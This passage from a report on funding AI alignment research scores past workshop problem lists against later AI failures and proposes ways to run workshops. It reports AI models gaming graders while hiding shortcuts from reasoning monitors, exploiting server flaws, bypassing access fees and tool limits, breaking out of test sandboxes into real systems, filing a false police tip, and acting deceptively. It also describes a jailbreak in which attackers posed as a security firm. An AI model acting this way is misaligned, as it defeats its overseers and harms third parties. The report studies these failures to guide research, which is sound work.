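If gaming also rose by 26 percent, a batch of tasks that began with 100 cases of gaming, 11 of them silent, would end with 126, about 46 of them silent. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would see the open cases fall from 89 to 80 and think the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of gaming stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run with the penalty showed two of the listed failures, gaming the grader and silent shortcuts.

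Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a different problem, in which the company's model, Claude, took actions it should not have taken on real websites and servers. It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that in one case Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders.

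OpenAI had similar trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that the model showed more deception and struggled to stay within its authorized tasks. The reference list therefore includes reports of both problems.

More serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three cases of Claude breaking into real organizations' systems.

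That search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later reported that it had missed some it should have included. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident. In all four, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described another lapse, in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company then paused its most advanced training for eleven days. These incidents fall under "breaking out of a test" on the list.

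The missed incident is also a reason to be cautious about the whole reference list, which can include only what companies look for and choose to publish.

Two more failures make models less reliable in ordinary use. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Models also guess with confidence when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits part of that model's improvement to fewer such errors. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 59 percent, according to the same firm's articles *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*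 (November 2026).

The contested accounts concern harm to people. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replied that it has strong protections for young users (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The courts have not resolved the claims.

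The other account concerns a strike in the 2026 war on Iran that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek, November 2026). Palantir, which makes the targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

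Several of the workshops also discussed attackers, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations. The group got past the model's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defenses.

Finally, lists of problems with autonomous vehicles should be compared with what has happened to real ones. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car struck her, wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's cars stuck at dark traffic lights, partly because so many of them sent confirmation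 requests to remote staff at once. Two Amazon delivery drones crashed during tests in Oregon in December 2024 after their sensors misread light rain. The software registered the drones as already on the ground and shut off the motors.

### Marking the lists

The marks in the next table are this report's own judgments, not findings from the cited works, so readers may reasonably dispute some of them. They cover the 2016 White House workshop, the 2020 assured autonomy report, NSF's 2023 solicitation and the 2023 AI Forward themes. The table also includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, for comparison because it came from six researchers rather than a funder's meeting. Points Amodei made in Pittsburgh while summarizing the paper are credited only to the paper.

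An entry counts if it describes a way for a system to fail or do harm. This leaves out obstacles to research, tasks for lawmakers, effects on jobs, and hopes such as faster science. It also leaves out methods, such as the better monitoring for "anomalous system behaviors" that NSF wanted. Every failure is an anomaly, so counting that phrase would credit NSF's solicitation with naming every problem that turned up.

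An entry fits a failure if a reader at the time would probably have accepted the failure as an example of that entry. An entry that fits three or more of the thirteen failures counts as vague.

| List | Named problem | Type | Failures it fits | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House workshop, 2016 | Systems that short-circuit their own reward | Specific | Gaming the grader | Horvitz described this behavior |
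| White House workshop, 2016 | Goals that miss what people want | Vague | Gaming the grader; overstepping permission; deception; breaking out of a test | A badly chosen goal could lead to any of them |
| White House workshop, 2016 | Events outside the designers' model | Vague | Unusual road scenes; failed handoffs; false sensor readings | Covers whatever designers did not expect |
| White House workshop, 2016 | Decisions nobody can explain | Specific | Silent shortcuts | The model's reasoning left out what it had done |
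| White House workshop, 2016 | Systems that keep learning after testing | Specific | None | No listed failure came from learning after release |
| White House workshop, 2016 | Systems that modify themselves | Specific | None | No listed failure involved this |
| White House workshop, 2016 | Deliberate misuse | Specific | AI-assisted attacks | Spies used a model against their targets |
| Assured autonomy report, 2020 | Surroundings that change without warning | Vague | Unusual road scenes; failed handoffs; false sensor readings | Fits a dragged pedestrian, a power cut and rain alike |
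| Assured autonomy report, 2020 | Rare situations on the road | Specific | Unusual road scenes | The report raised it for self-driving cars |
| Assured autonomy report, 2020 | Confusion when a machine hands control to a person | Specific | Failed handoffs | Waymo's cars were stuck waiting for staff |
| Assured autonomy report, 2020 | People who trust a machine too much | Specific | Over-reliance in targeting | Fits the officials' account of Minab |
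| Assured autonomy report, 2020 | Inputs designed to mislead learned software | Specific | AI-assisted attacks | The spies misled the model about their purpose |
| Assured autonomy report, 2020 | Decisions that users can't follow | Specific | Silent shortcuts | Same reason as for the 2016 workshop |
| Assured autonomy report, 2020 | Learning unsafe behavior | Vague | Gaming the grader; overstepping permission; deception; breaking out of a test | Fits almost anything bad that a model learns |
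| Assured autonomy report, 2020 | Erosion of human skills | Specific | None | Not among the thirteen |
| Assured autonomy report, 2020 | Data collection that people don't notice | Specific | None | Not among the thirteen |
| NSF solicitation, 2023 | Unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data | Specific | Confident guessing | Nearly the same problem |
| NSF solicitation, 2023 | Competently achieving an unintended objective | Specific | Gaming the grader | The model got good at earning grades, not at the task |
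| NSF solicitation, 2023 | Lack of robustness in extreme or unseen conditions | Vague | Unusual road scenes; failed handoffs; false sensor readings; training that doesn't carry over | Fits cars, drones and chatbots |
| NSF solicitation, 2023 | Prediction errors and crashes | Vague | Confident guessing; unusual road scenes; false sensor readings | Fits most malfunctions |
| NSF solicitation, 2023 | Human error | Specific | Breaking out of a test | Testers left a connection open by mistake |
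| NSF solicitation, 2023 | Behavior that outside testing can't reveal | Specific | Silent shortcuts | Neither a good grade nor the reasoning showed the shortcut |
| AI Forward, 2023 | Human-AI alignment | Vague | Gaming the grader; overstepping permission; deception; breaking out of a test; training that doesn't carry over | The name of a whole field |
| AI Forward, 2023 | People's values used as a weapon | Specific | None | No listed failure involved this |
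| AI Forward, 2023 | AI-enabled attacks | Specific | AI-assisted attacks | The same problem |
| AI Forward, 2023 | People lulled by an AI's confident tone | Specific | Over-reliance in targeting | Loose fit, because nobody has shown that tone mattered |
| AI Forward, 2023 | AI that can't judge its own strengths and weaknesses | Specific | Confident guessing | The model didn't act on what it didn't know |
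| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Negative side effects | Specific | Overstepping permission | A test left a false tip with a real police force |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Reward hacking | Specific | Gaming the grader | The same problem |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Scalable oversight | Specific | Silent shortcuts | A cheap sign of good behavior became misleading |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Safe exploration | Specific | Breaking out of a test | Trial and error reached real systems |
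| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Robustness to distributional shift | Vague | Confident guessing; training that doesn't carry over; unusual road scenes; failed handoffs; false sensor readings | Fits most failures in unfamiliar conditions |

### What happens without the vague entries

To get the scores on the right, the vague entries have to come off each list before the counting starts.

| List | Precision, all entries | Recall, all entries | Precision, specific entries | Recall, specific entries |
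|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House workshop, 2016 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 9/13 = 0.69 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/13 = 0.23 |
| Assured autonomy report, 2020 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 10/13 = 0.77 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/13 = 0.38 |
| NSF solicitation, 2023 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 8/13 = 0.62 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/13 = 0.31 |
| AI Forward, 2023 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 8/13 = 0.62 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/13 = 0.23 |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 9/13 = 0.69 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/13 = 0.31 |

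Removing the one or two vague entries from each list hardly changes precision, but it cuts recall by at least half. Those entries account for most of each list's apparent foresight. A program manager who read "learning unsafe behavior" in 2020 could not have predicted from it that a model would one day hide shortcuts or break into another company.

The differences between the lists are too small to rank them. The NSF solicitation has only four specific entries, so one changed mark makes a large difference. A skeptic could say that by "human error" NSF meant a tired operator, not a badly configured test. Without that match, the solicitation's precision on specific entries falls from 1.00 to 0.75 and its recall from 0.31 to 0.23. The comparison is also uneven, because the 2016 workshop's problems had ten years to turn up, while the 2023 lists were written after seven more years of AI development.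 The 2020 report is much longer than the others, which helps its recall.

The differences between the lists are more informative than the totals. This table shows whether each list had a specific entry for each failure, only a vague one, or none.

| Failure | Workshop, 2016 | Assured autonomy, 2020 | NSF, 2023 | AI Forward, 2023 | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming the grader | Specific | Vague | Specific | Vague | Specific |
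| Silent shortcuts | Specific | Specific | Specific | None | Specific |
| Overstepping permission | Vague | Vague | None | Vague | Specific |
| Deception | Vague | Vague | None | Vague | None |
| Breaking out of a test | Vague | Vague | Specific | Vague | Specific |
| Training that doesn't carry over | None | None | Vague | Vague | Vague |
| Confident guessing | None | None | Specific | Specific | Vague |
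| Harm to vulnerable users | None | None | None | None | None |
| Over-reliance in targeting | None | Specific | None | Specific | None |
| Unusual road scenes | Vague | Specific | Vague | None | Vague |
| Failed handoffs | Vague | Specific | Vague | None | Vague |
| False sensor readings | Vague | Vague | Vague | None | Vague |
| AI-assisted attacks | Specific | Specific | None | Specific | None |

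Together, the specific entries on the four funders' lists cover eight of the thirteen failures, but no single list covers more than five. The 2020 autonomy researchers wrote about operators and roads, while NSF wrote about models that are wrong without showing it. The four specific matches for Amodei and colleagues all concern how developers train and supervise a system rather than the people who use it.

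No list had an entry for harm to vulnerable users. Topcu and colleagues came closest by including mental harm in a general classification of the effects of autonomy, but their examples were about trucks, streets and traffic. None of the lists had a specific entry for deception either, though DARPA included it in AI Forge in 2026, after companies had begun to report it.

Some of these gaps were deliberate. NSF had ruled out research on securing systems against attackers, so AI-assisted attacks are missing from its list more because of a division of labor than a lack of foresight.

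The scores also don't weight failures by severity, so a crashed delivery drone counts as much as a bombed school. They depend on the contested accounts too. Without the lawsuits and the Minab strike, eleven failures remain, and precision drops from 0.75 to 0.50 for AI Forward's specific entries and from 0.71 to 0.57 for the 2020 report.

### Whether the comparison is fair

People who check an old list of problems against later events already know what happened, so they can easily read those events into the list's wording. Few readers of the phrase "scalable oversight" in 2016 would have pictured a model that writes out its reasoning but leaves out the shortcut it took, although the match seems natural in 2026.

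A funder could measure this bias by mixing the real failures with invented ones, such as a trading program that shuts down a stock exchange. People who don't know which are real would then do the matching. If "events outside the designers' model" fits three of thirteen real failures and three of thirteen invented ones, its matches are meaningless. No one has tested the marks above this way, and the vague entries would probably do badly.

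Some of the problems had already turned up before they were named, though in hindsight the lists can look like predictions. In 2013 a program that had learned to play Tetris paused the game forever just before it would have lost, so reward hacking was not new in 2016. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone, two years before the assured autonomy report warned about handoffs and too much trust. ChatGPT users already knew by February 2023 that chatbots could be confidently wrong. Naming these problems took little foresight, but choosing ones that lasted still deserves credit, because that matters to a funder whose grants take three years to produce results.

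Another objection is that a funder may be right to pay for work on a disaster that probably won't happen. Suppose a list has ten independent problems, each with a 5 percent chance of turning up within a decade and each able to kill thousands of people. The chance that none of them turns up is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The list would then have a precision of zero, even though it was sensible. Mallah's concern about systems that modify themselves may be a problem of this kind.

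This is a good reason not to mark a list down for low precision. It is a much weaker excuse for low recall, because a serious failure that nobody named is a gap whatever the list was for.

A problem may also be absent because research prevented it. A workshop that succeeded in this way could score lower on precision than one whose problems nobody solved. For example, if every company got its rate of confident guessing down to Gemini 4 Argon's 4 percent, the problem might not make a reference list in 2030, and NSF would lose a match because researchers had done what it asked.

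However, five of the listed problems match no case here, more likely because few developers had put the relevant systems into wide use than because research prevented the problems. There is no sign that research stopped systems from modifying themselves or from going wrong as they learned after release.

The 2020 report's entry on the erosion of human skills counts as a miss because the reference list of 13 failures wrongly omits it. A Polish study published in 2025 examined doctors who had become used to AI help in finding growths during colonoscopies. They found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they later did without it. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop. Adding skill erosion as a fourteenth failure would raise the 2020 report's precision on specific entries from 0.71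 to 0.86, and its recall from 0.38 to 0.43.

The last objection applies mainly to DARPA and the other defense funders, whose users face failures that companies rarely report. An enemy may jam a drone's radio link, feed it false positions or capture it. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research group, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian jamming. People were steering most of those drones, so the losses were not failures of autonomy, but autonomous drones also depend on their sensors. Topcu and colleagues had warned that autonomous systems need sensor signals and commands to arrive unmodified, and that limited power and computing make these systems harder to protect. The 2020 report would probably score better against a military reference list.

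It might also improve AI Forward's score. DARPA wanted ideas for national security missions, but only one of the thirteen failures is military, and the Pentagon has not publicly explained its causes. Officials with access to classified incident reports could repeat the scoring with a better list.

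## How a funder should use workshops for alignment research

A well-chosen list of problems does little good unless capable researchers apply to work on them. Economists who study what attracts applicants have mostly looked at medicine, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps detailed records. Their results concern grants, not workshops, but they give an alignment funder some idea of what a new list can change.

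### The price of changing topic

NIH lets most researchers propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls, which set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumors in children. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

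In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers also estimated how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their usual work, based on how closely each call matched their earlier papers and whether they applied. The paper concluded that even a small change of direction is expensive. According to its online appendix, a one-standard-deviation change takes a fourfold increase in expected funding, which is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. An abstract of an earlier draft, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave this as an extra $1 million a year.

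One standard deviation is not a large move. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. The possible next projects are a dengue vaccine, a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, and a way to monitor genetic changes in viruses, all still within virology.

Suppose a funder could spend $20 million on 40 grants of $500,000 for work its applicants already do, but a workshop recommends a topic one standard deviation away from that work. If the NIH ratio held and the chance of winning stayed the same, the funder would have to offer $2 million per grant to attract the same people, so it could afford only ten grants. The projects would be larger, but the new topic would have to be much more valuable to justify the change.

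Familiarity with the topic also had more effect than money on who applied. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that being among the 1 percent of scientists whose work was closest to a call had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile of closeness. This may help explain why funding from NSF's broad call for safe learning-enabled systems went largely to control engineers.

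Switching topics may cost less in alignment research than in biomedicine, where a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost over $100,000. A machine-learning researcher can often work on a new topic with the same computers. Targeted money can be well spent despite the cost of switching, because the calls Myers studied seemed to attract more productive scientists.

A convener should still ask which participants could move to a proposed topic and what they would need to do so. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. An alignment funder could offer one, such as six months' salary and computing for a security researcher to learn interpretability before proposing a project.

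### What experts can and can't judge

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 short proposals to score, and hid the names of applicants and evaluators. Evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, scoring the closest about 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant.

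The reviewers also marked down the most novel proposals, those with the largest share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty did improve a proposal's score. In an earlier version of the paper, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's ranking by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. They couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

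The evaluators' harshness toward familiar work suggests that experts don't always favor their own field. But these evaluators were anonymously scoring strangers' ideas. At a workshop, people speak up for whole subjects in front of an official who may fund them, so they have a much stronger temptation to favor their own. The harshness could also skew a funder's rankings. If interpretability researchers rate the interpretability problems and outsiders rate everything else, interpretability may lose a point just because of who rated it. Each problem therefore needs a similar mix of insider and outsider raters.

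Reviewers seem better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking good ones. An analysis of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants found that a score one standard deviation worse went with 15 percent fewer citations, even among applicants with similar records. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) later reanalyzed the 102,740 of those grants that had scored in the top 20 percent, the range where most funding decisions are now made. Within this group, scores explained only about 1 percent of the variation in productivity.

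In pairs of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only about 54 percent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17 percent produced no citations. Citations are a poor measure of value, and older grants had more time to collect them, but these figures give no reason to think that experts can tell the fifth-best idea from the tenth-best.

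Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20 percent of proposals and let the agency choose among them at random or by its own priorities. Experts at a workshop could similarly remove the problems that few of them take seriously, and the program manager could choose among the rest based on who else is funding them.

### Meetings that connect researchers

DARPA's program managers have used meetings to do more than draw up lists. For *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs (2010) interviewed fifty program managers, professors and company researchers about four chip technologies that the agency supported between 1992 and 2008.

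One program manager recalled an engineer from UCLA who brought a graph, with only two data points, of how adding germanium changed a property of silicon. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program," received another data point by fax the next day, and sent the engineer a small grant. The manager also called an IBM researcher working on the same thing and gave that project about $2 million.

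DARPA then required the people it funded to present their work to one another at workshops. Two of the leading researchers on these materials, one at IBM, had never published or patented anything together. Fuchs argues that such scientists tend to guard their early results, and that the required meetings made them share. These workshops took place after DARPA had awarded the funding, so they couldn't have biased the choice of topic.

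The workshops may have made the research more uniform, however. A professor who attended a later DARPA workshop complained that the companies were all telling each other their plans and doing the same thing. Some program managers guarded against this by paying for rival approaches. One funded six teams, reasoning that if the agency funded only four and they all failed, it might have left out the two that would have succeeded.

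Fuchs's interviews are good evidence of how these meetings worked but weak evidence of how much they achieved. Two of the four technologies had already reached mainstream production when Fuchs studied them, and nobody knows what the same researchers would have done without DARPA. In later slides, Fuchs (2019) called large-scale causal evaluation of such agencies "elusive."

### When a workshop pays for itself

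Take an invented agency with $20 million for alignment research. A workshop would cost $0.3 million, and the program manager thinks it has a 20 percent chance of moving 30 percent of the budget to work worth 50 percent more. If it succeeds, it moves $6 million and gains research worth another $3 million. The expected gain is 0.2 × $3 million = $0.6 million, twice the cost. The general rule is:

break-even chance = cost of the workshop ÷ (budget × share moved × improvement)

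Here that is 0.3 ÷ (20 × 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.1, so the workshop breaks even at a 10 percent chance of success. With a $2 million budget, it would break even only if it were certain to succeed. NSF paid $93,856 for the 2022 workshop at Berkeley. At that price, the break-even chance falls to about 3 percent with the $20 million budget and 31 percent with the $2 million budget.

This leaves out the possibility that the workshop makes the program worse. If there is also a 5 percent chance that it moves the $6 million to work worth 50 percent less, the expected gain falls from $0.6 million to $0.45 million.

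Delay can do more damage. If alignment research loses 1 percent of its value for every month it starts late, because companies release new models in the meantime, a three-month delay would cost $0.6 million. That would cancel the expected gain and raise the break-even chance to 30 percent. The Computing Community Consortium's workshops take at least seven months from planning to report, and a delay that long would raise the break-even chance to about 57 percent. The agency should therefore draft the solicitation while it plans the meeting, and ask for a two-page list within a week instead of a long report.

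The 50 percent improvement is a guess, but gains of that kind are plausible. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a national survey of researchers to estimate that allocating the current science budget more efficiently could be worth billions of dollars. They found that productivity varies enormously among researchers and that better ways to identify talented scientists could bring substantial gains. A program manager should therefore use the workshop to look for people as well as topics.

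### A procedure for the workshop

Suppose the same agency has settled how it will spend $14 million and wants advice on the other $6 million.

Before inviting anyone, the program manager writes down what has to be decided, who will decide it and by when, and how the agency would spend the $6 million without a workshop. The manager dates and keeps this record. Comparing it with the final awards will show what the workshop changed, which was impossible to establish for most of the earlier meetings.

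The participants then rank the problems privately, before they hear each other's opinions. Each could divide the $6 million among the problems and explain the largest amount in a sentence. This keeps the opinions independent and gives the organizers a record to compare with the final list.

A funder should invite people from several research communities to an alignment workshop, including people who train frontier models, academics who study models' internal workings, security testers, safety engineers from aviation or medicine, and accident investigators. Some of those invited should have no prospect of a grant. Because guest lists tend to carry over from one meeting to the next, the funder could reserve half the places for people it has never funded.

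Each proposed problem needs a short form that names a failure the research would prevent and lists who else funds the work. The failure should be as specific as "a model passes its safety tests because it recognizes them, and then deletes a customer's records", not a general goal like "better evaluation". Company staff may not want to reveal their plans in front of competitors, so the program manager should ask them privately what they already fund.

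The organizers also need to record dissent. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that agencies usually average reviewers' scores, which works against novel ideas because reviewers rarely agree on them. Anyone whose rating is far from the rest should write down why. The agency could then reserve $1 million of the $6 million for a problem that a few participants ranked first and most ranked last, provided the program manager finds the minority's reasons convincing.

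After making the awards, the agency should publish a table showing how many proposals and awards each problem on the list received, and why any problem received no awards. The remedy depends on the reason. If nobody applied, the grants may have been too small to make researchers switch topics, but if the proposals were poor, the field may need training first.

The last step is to set dates for revising and scoring the list. AI Forge revises its list every six months, which suits a field with frequent surprises. A project should be able to continue even if its problem leaves the list. People who did not attend the workshop should score the list after the first projects finish. The Institute for Progress has recommended that NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy each set up a unit to study how well their own funding methods work, and such a unit could do the scoring.

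| Step | How it goes wrong | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| State the decision | Officials have already decided and want support | Nobody can name a result that would change the plan |
| Collect private rankings | Participants guess what the funder wants | Most top choices repeat phrases from the invitation |
| Invite across communities | One group dominates and the others send a token guest | The final list matches the largest group's specialty |
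| Name the failure and other funders | Proposers write something that fits any project | The same failure appears on forms for unrelated problems |
| Record dissent | People drop their objections to be polite | The rankings disagreed but the report doesn't |
| Publish how the list became awards | Officials quietly drop a difficult problem | Outsiders can't tell whether anyone applied to work on it |
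| Set dates for revision and scoring | The list only grows, or changes too fast to follow | Nobody can say what result would remove an entry |

### Alternatives to a workshop

A workshop suits a fast-moving field when knowledge is spread across groups that rarely talk to each other and the funder still has a large sum to allocate. Otherwise, another method may work better.

| Method | Suits a field that changes within months when | Poor choice when |
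|---|---|---|
| Agenda the funder writes itself | Its staff follow the research closely and can rewrite the agenda every year | The staff know only one part of the field |
| Open call | Nobody can predict which problem will matter next | The funder needs work on a particular failure |
| Program manager's discretion | A new failure calls for small experiments within weeks | One person's mistake would waste most of the budget |
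| Prize | Anyone can check success, and the goal will still matter at the deadline | Contestants can meet the target without solving the problem |

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, wrote its own agenda for 2026, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, with advice from experts in universities, companies and nonprofits. The agenda has three aims: to understand and forecast misalignment, to develop measurements and remedies that work in new situations, and to oversee systems that are more capable than their supervisors or that interact with one another. Each aim has a set of questions, such as when AI agents learn to cooperate in ways that defeat oversight.

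The agenda covers one year, and applicants may propose something else if it clearly serves the same aims, whereas AI Forge requires each proposal to address a listed challenge. Schmidt Sciences set a deadline of May 17 and planned to decide over the summer. It offered one- to three-year grants in two sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to $5 million or more. The larger grants are big enough to pay some researchers to change topic, judging by Myers's estimate of about $4 million for a 30 percent change.

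The selection rules also matter. Schmidt Sciences warned that proposals for new tests would do badly unless they argued convincingly that the test measures or predicts what it is supposed to. It also wanted applicants to explain what they would learn if the project failed. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists finding approaches "resistant to obsolescence" among the program's goals. That goal makes sense for grants that may run three years, although reviewers can only guess which approaches will meet it.

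The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs another such program. It launched a fund of more than £15 million on July 30, 2025 (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 20, 2026, less than seven months later, the fund had grown to £27 million and made its first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AI Forge had announced no awards more than ten months after its workshop. This comparison somewhat favors the institute because it leaves out the time staff spent preparing before the launch.

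A funder that writes its own agenda may still depend on companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the UK fund, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also back it. Funding may also be interrupted. The government said in February that a second round would follow, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. A researcher who changed topic to win one of the first grants may have to change back when the money runs out, as the NIH winners tended to do.

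An open call lets researchers propose whatever they think matters, so it can bring in a problem that nobody on the funder's staff has heard of. It also spares researchers most of the work of switching topics. But applicants will mostly propose more of what they already do, and reviewers may mark down the most unusual proposals. Open calls are better for finding new problems than for getting more people to work on a known one.

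Few funders can act faster than a program manager who needs only two people's approval, as DARPA's managers did, according to *Cloning DARPA Successfully* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. If a company reported that its model had begun hiding its reasoning, such a manager could pay three groups $100,000 each to try to reproduce the behavior within weeks.

In the memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) suggests recruiting researchers for fixed terms to run grants of this kind through two existing NSF programs. The plan also includes fellowships for young researchers and would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants. Kraprayoon reports that an earlier NSF program of quick grants produced transformative results in more than 10 percent of its projects.

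Discretion is risky because the results depend so much on who exercises it. ITIF's *US Science System Needs Reform, Not Arbitrary Funding Cuts* (2026) warns that replacing peer review with political discretion may tie research to short-term political priorities. A technical expert with a fixed term is in a different position from a political appointee, but can still back the wrong method for years, as Joshua Elliott's language-processing program at DARPA showed. Funders would limit the damage by keeping grants small and publishing their reasons for each choice.

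Prizes pay only for success, so they need a target that anyone can check. A funder would have no good way to award a prize for explaining why a model deceives people, but it could award one for detecting hidden behaviors. It could train such behaviors into 20 models, mix them with 20 clean ones, and pay $1 million to the first team that identifies at least 18 of the altered models with no more than two false alarms. Teams might win by detecting traces of the training method, which wouldn't help find behaviors that arose naturally, so the organizers should use several methods and keep some secret. Prizes also favor teams that can pay their own costs until they win, but a funder could help university teams by lending them computing time.

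The agency with $20 million can combine these methods. It could spend $12 million on an agenda its staff rewrite every year, give a program manager $2 million for quick experiments, and use the workshop to decide how to spend the remaining $6 million. If the quick experiments uncover a serious new failure, the agency can add it to the agenda without waiting for another meeting.
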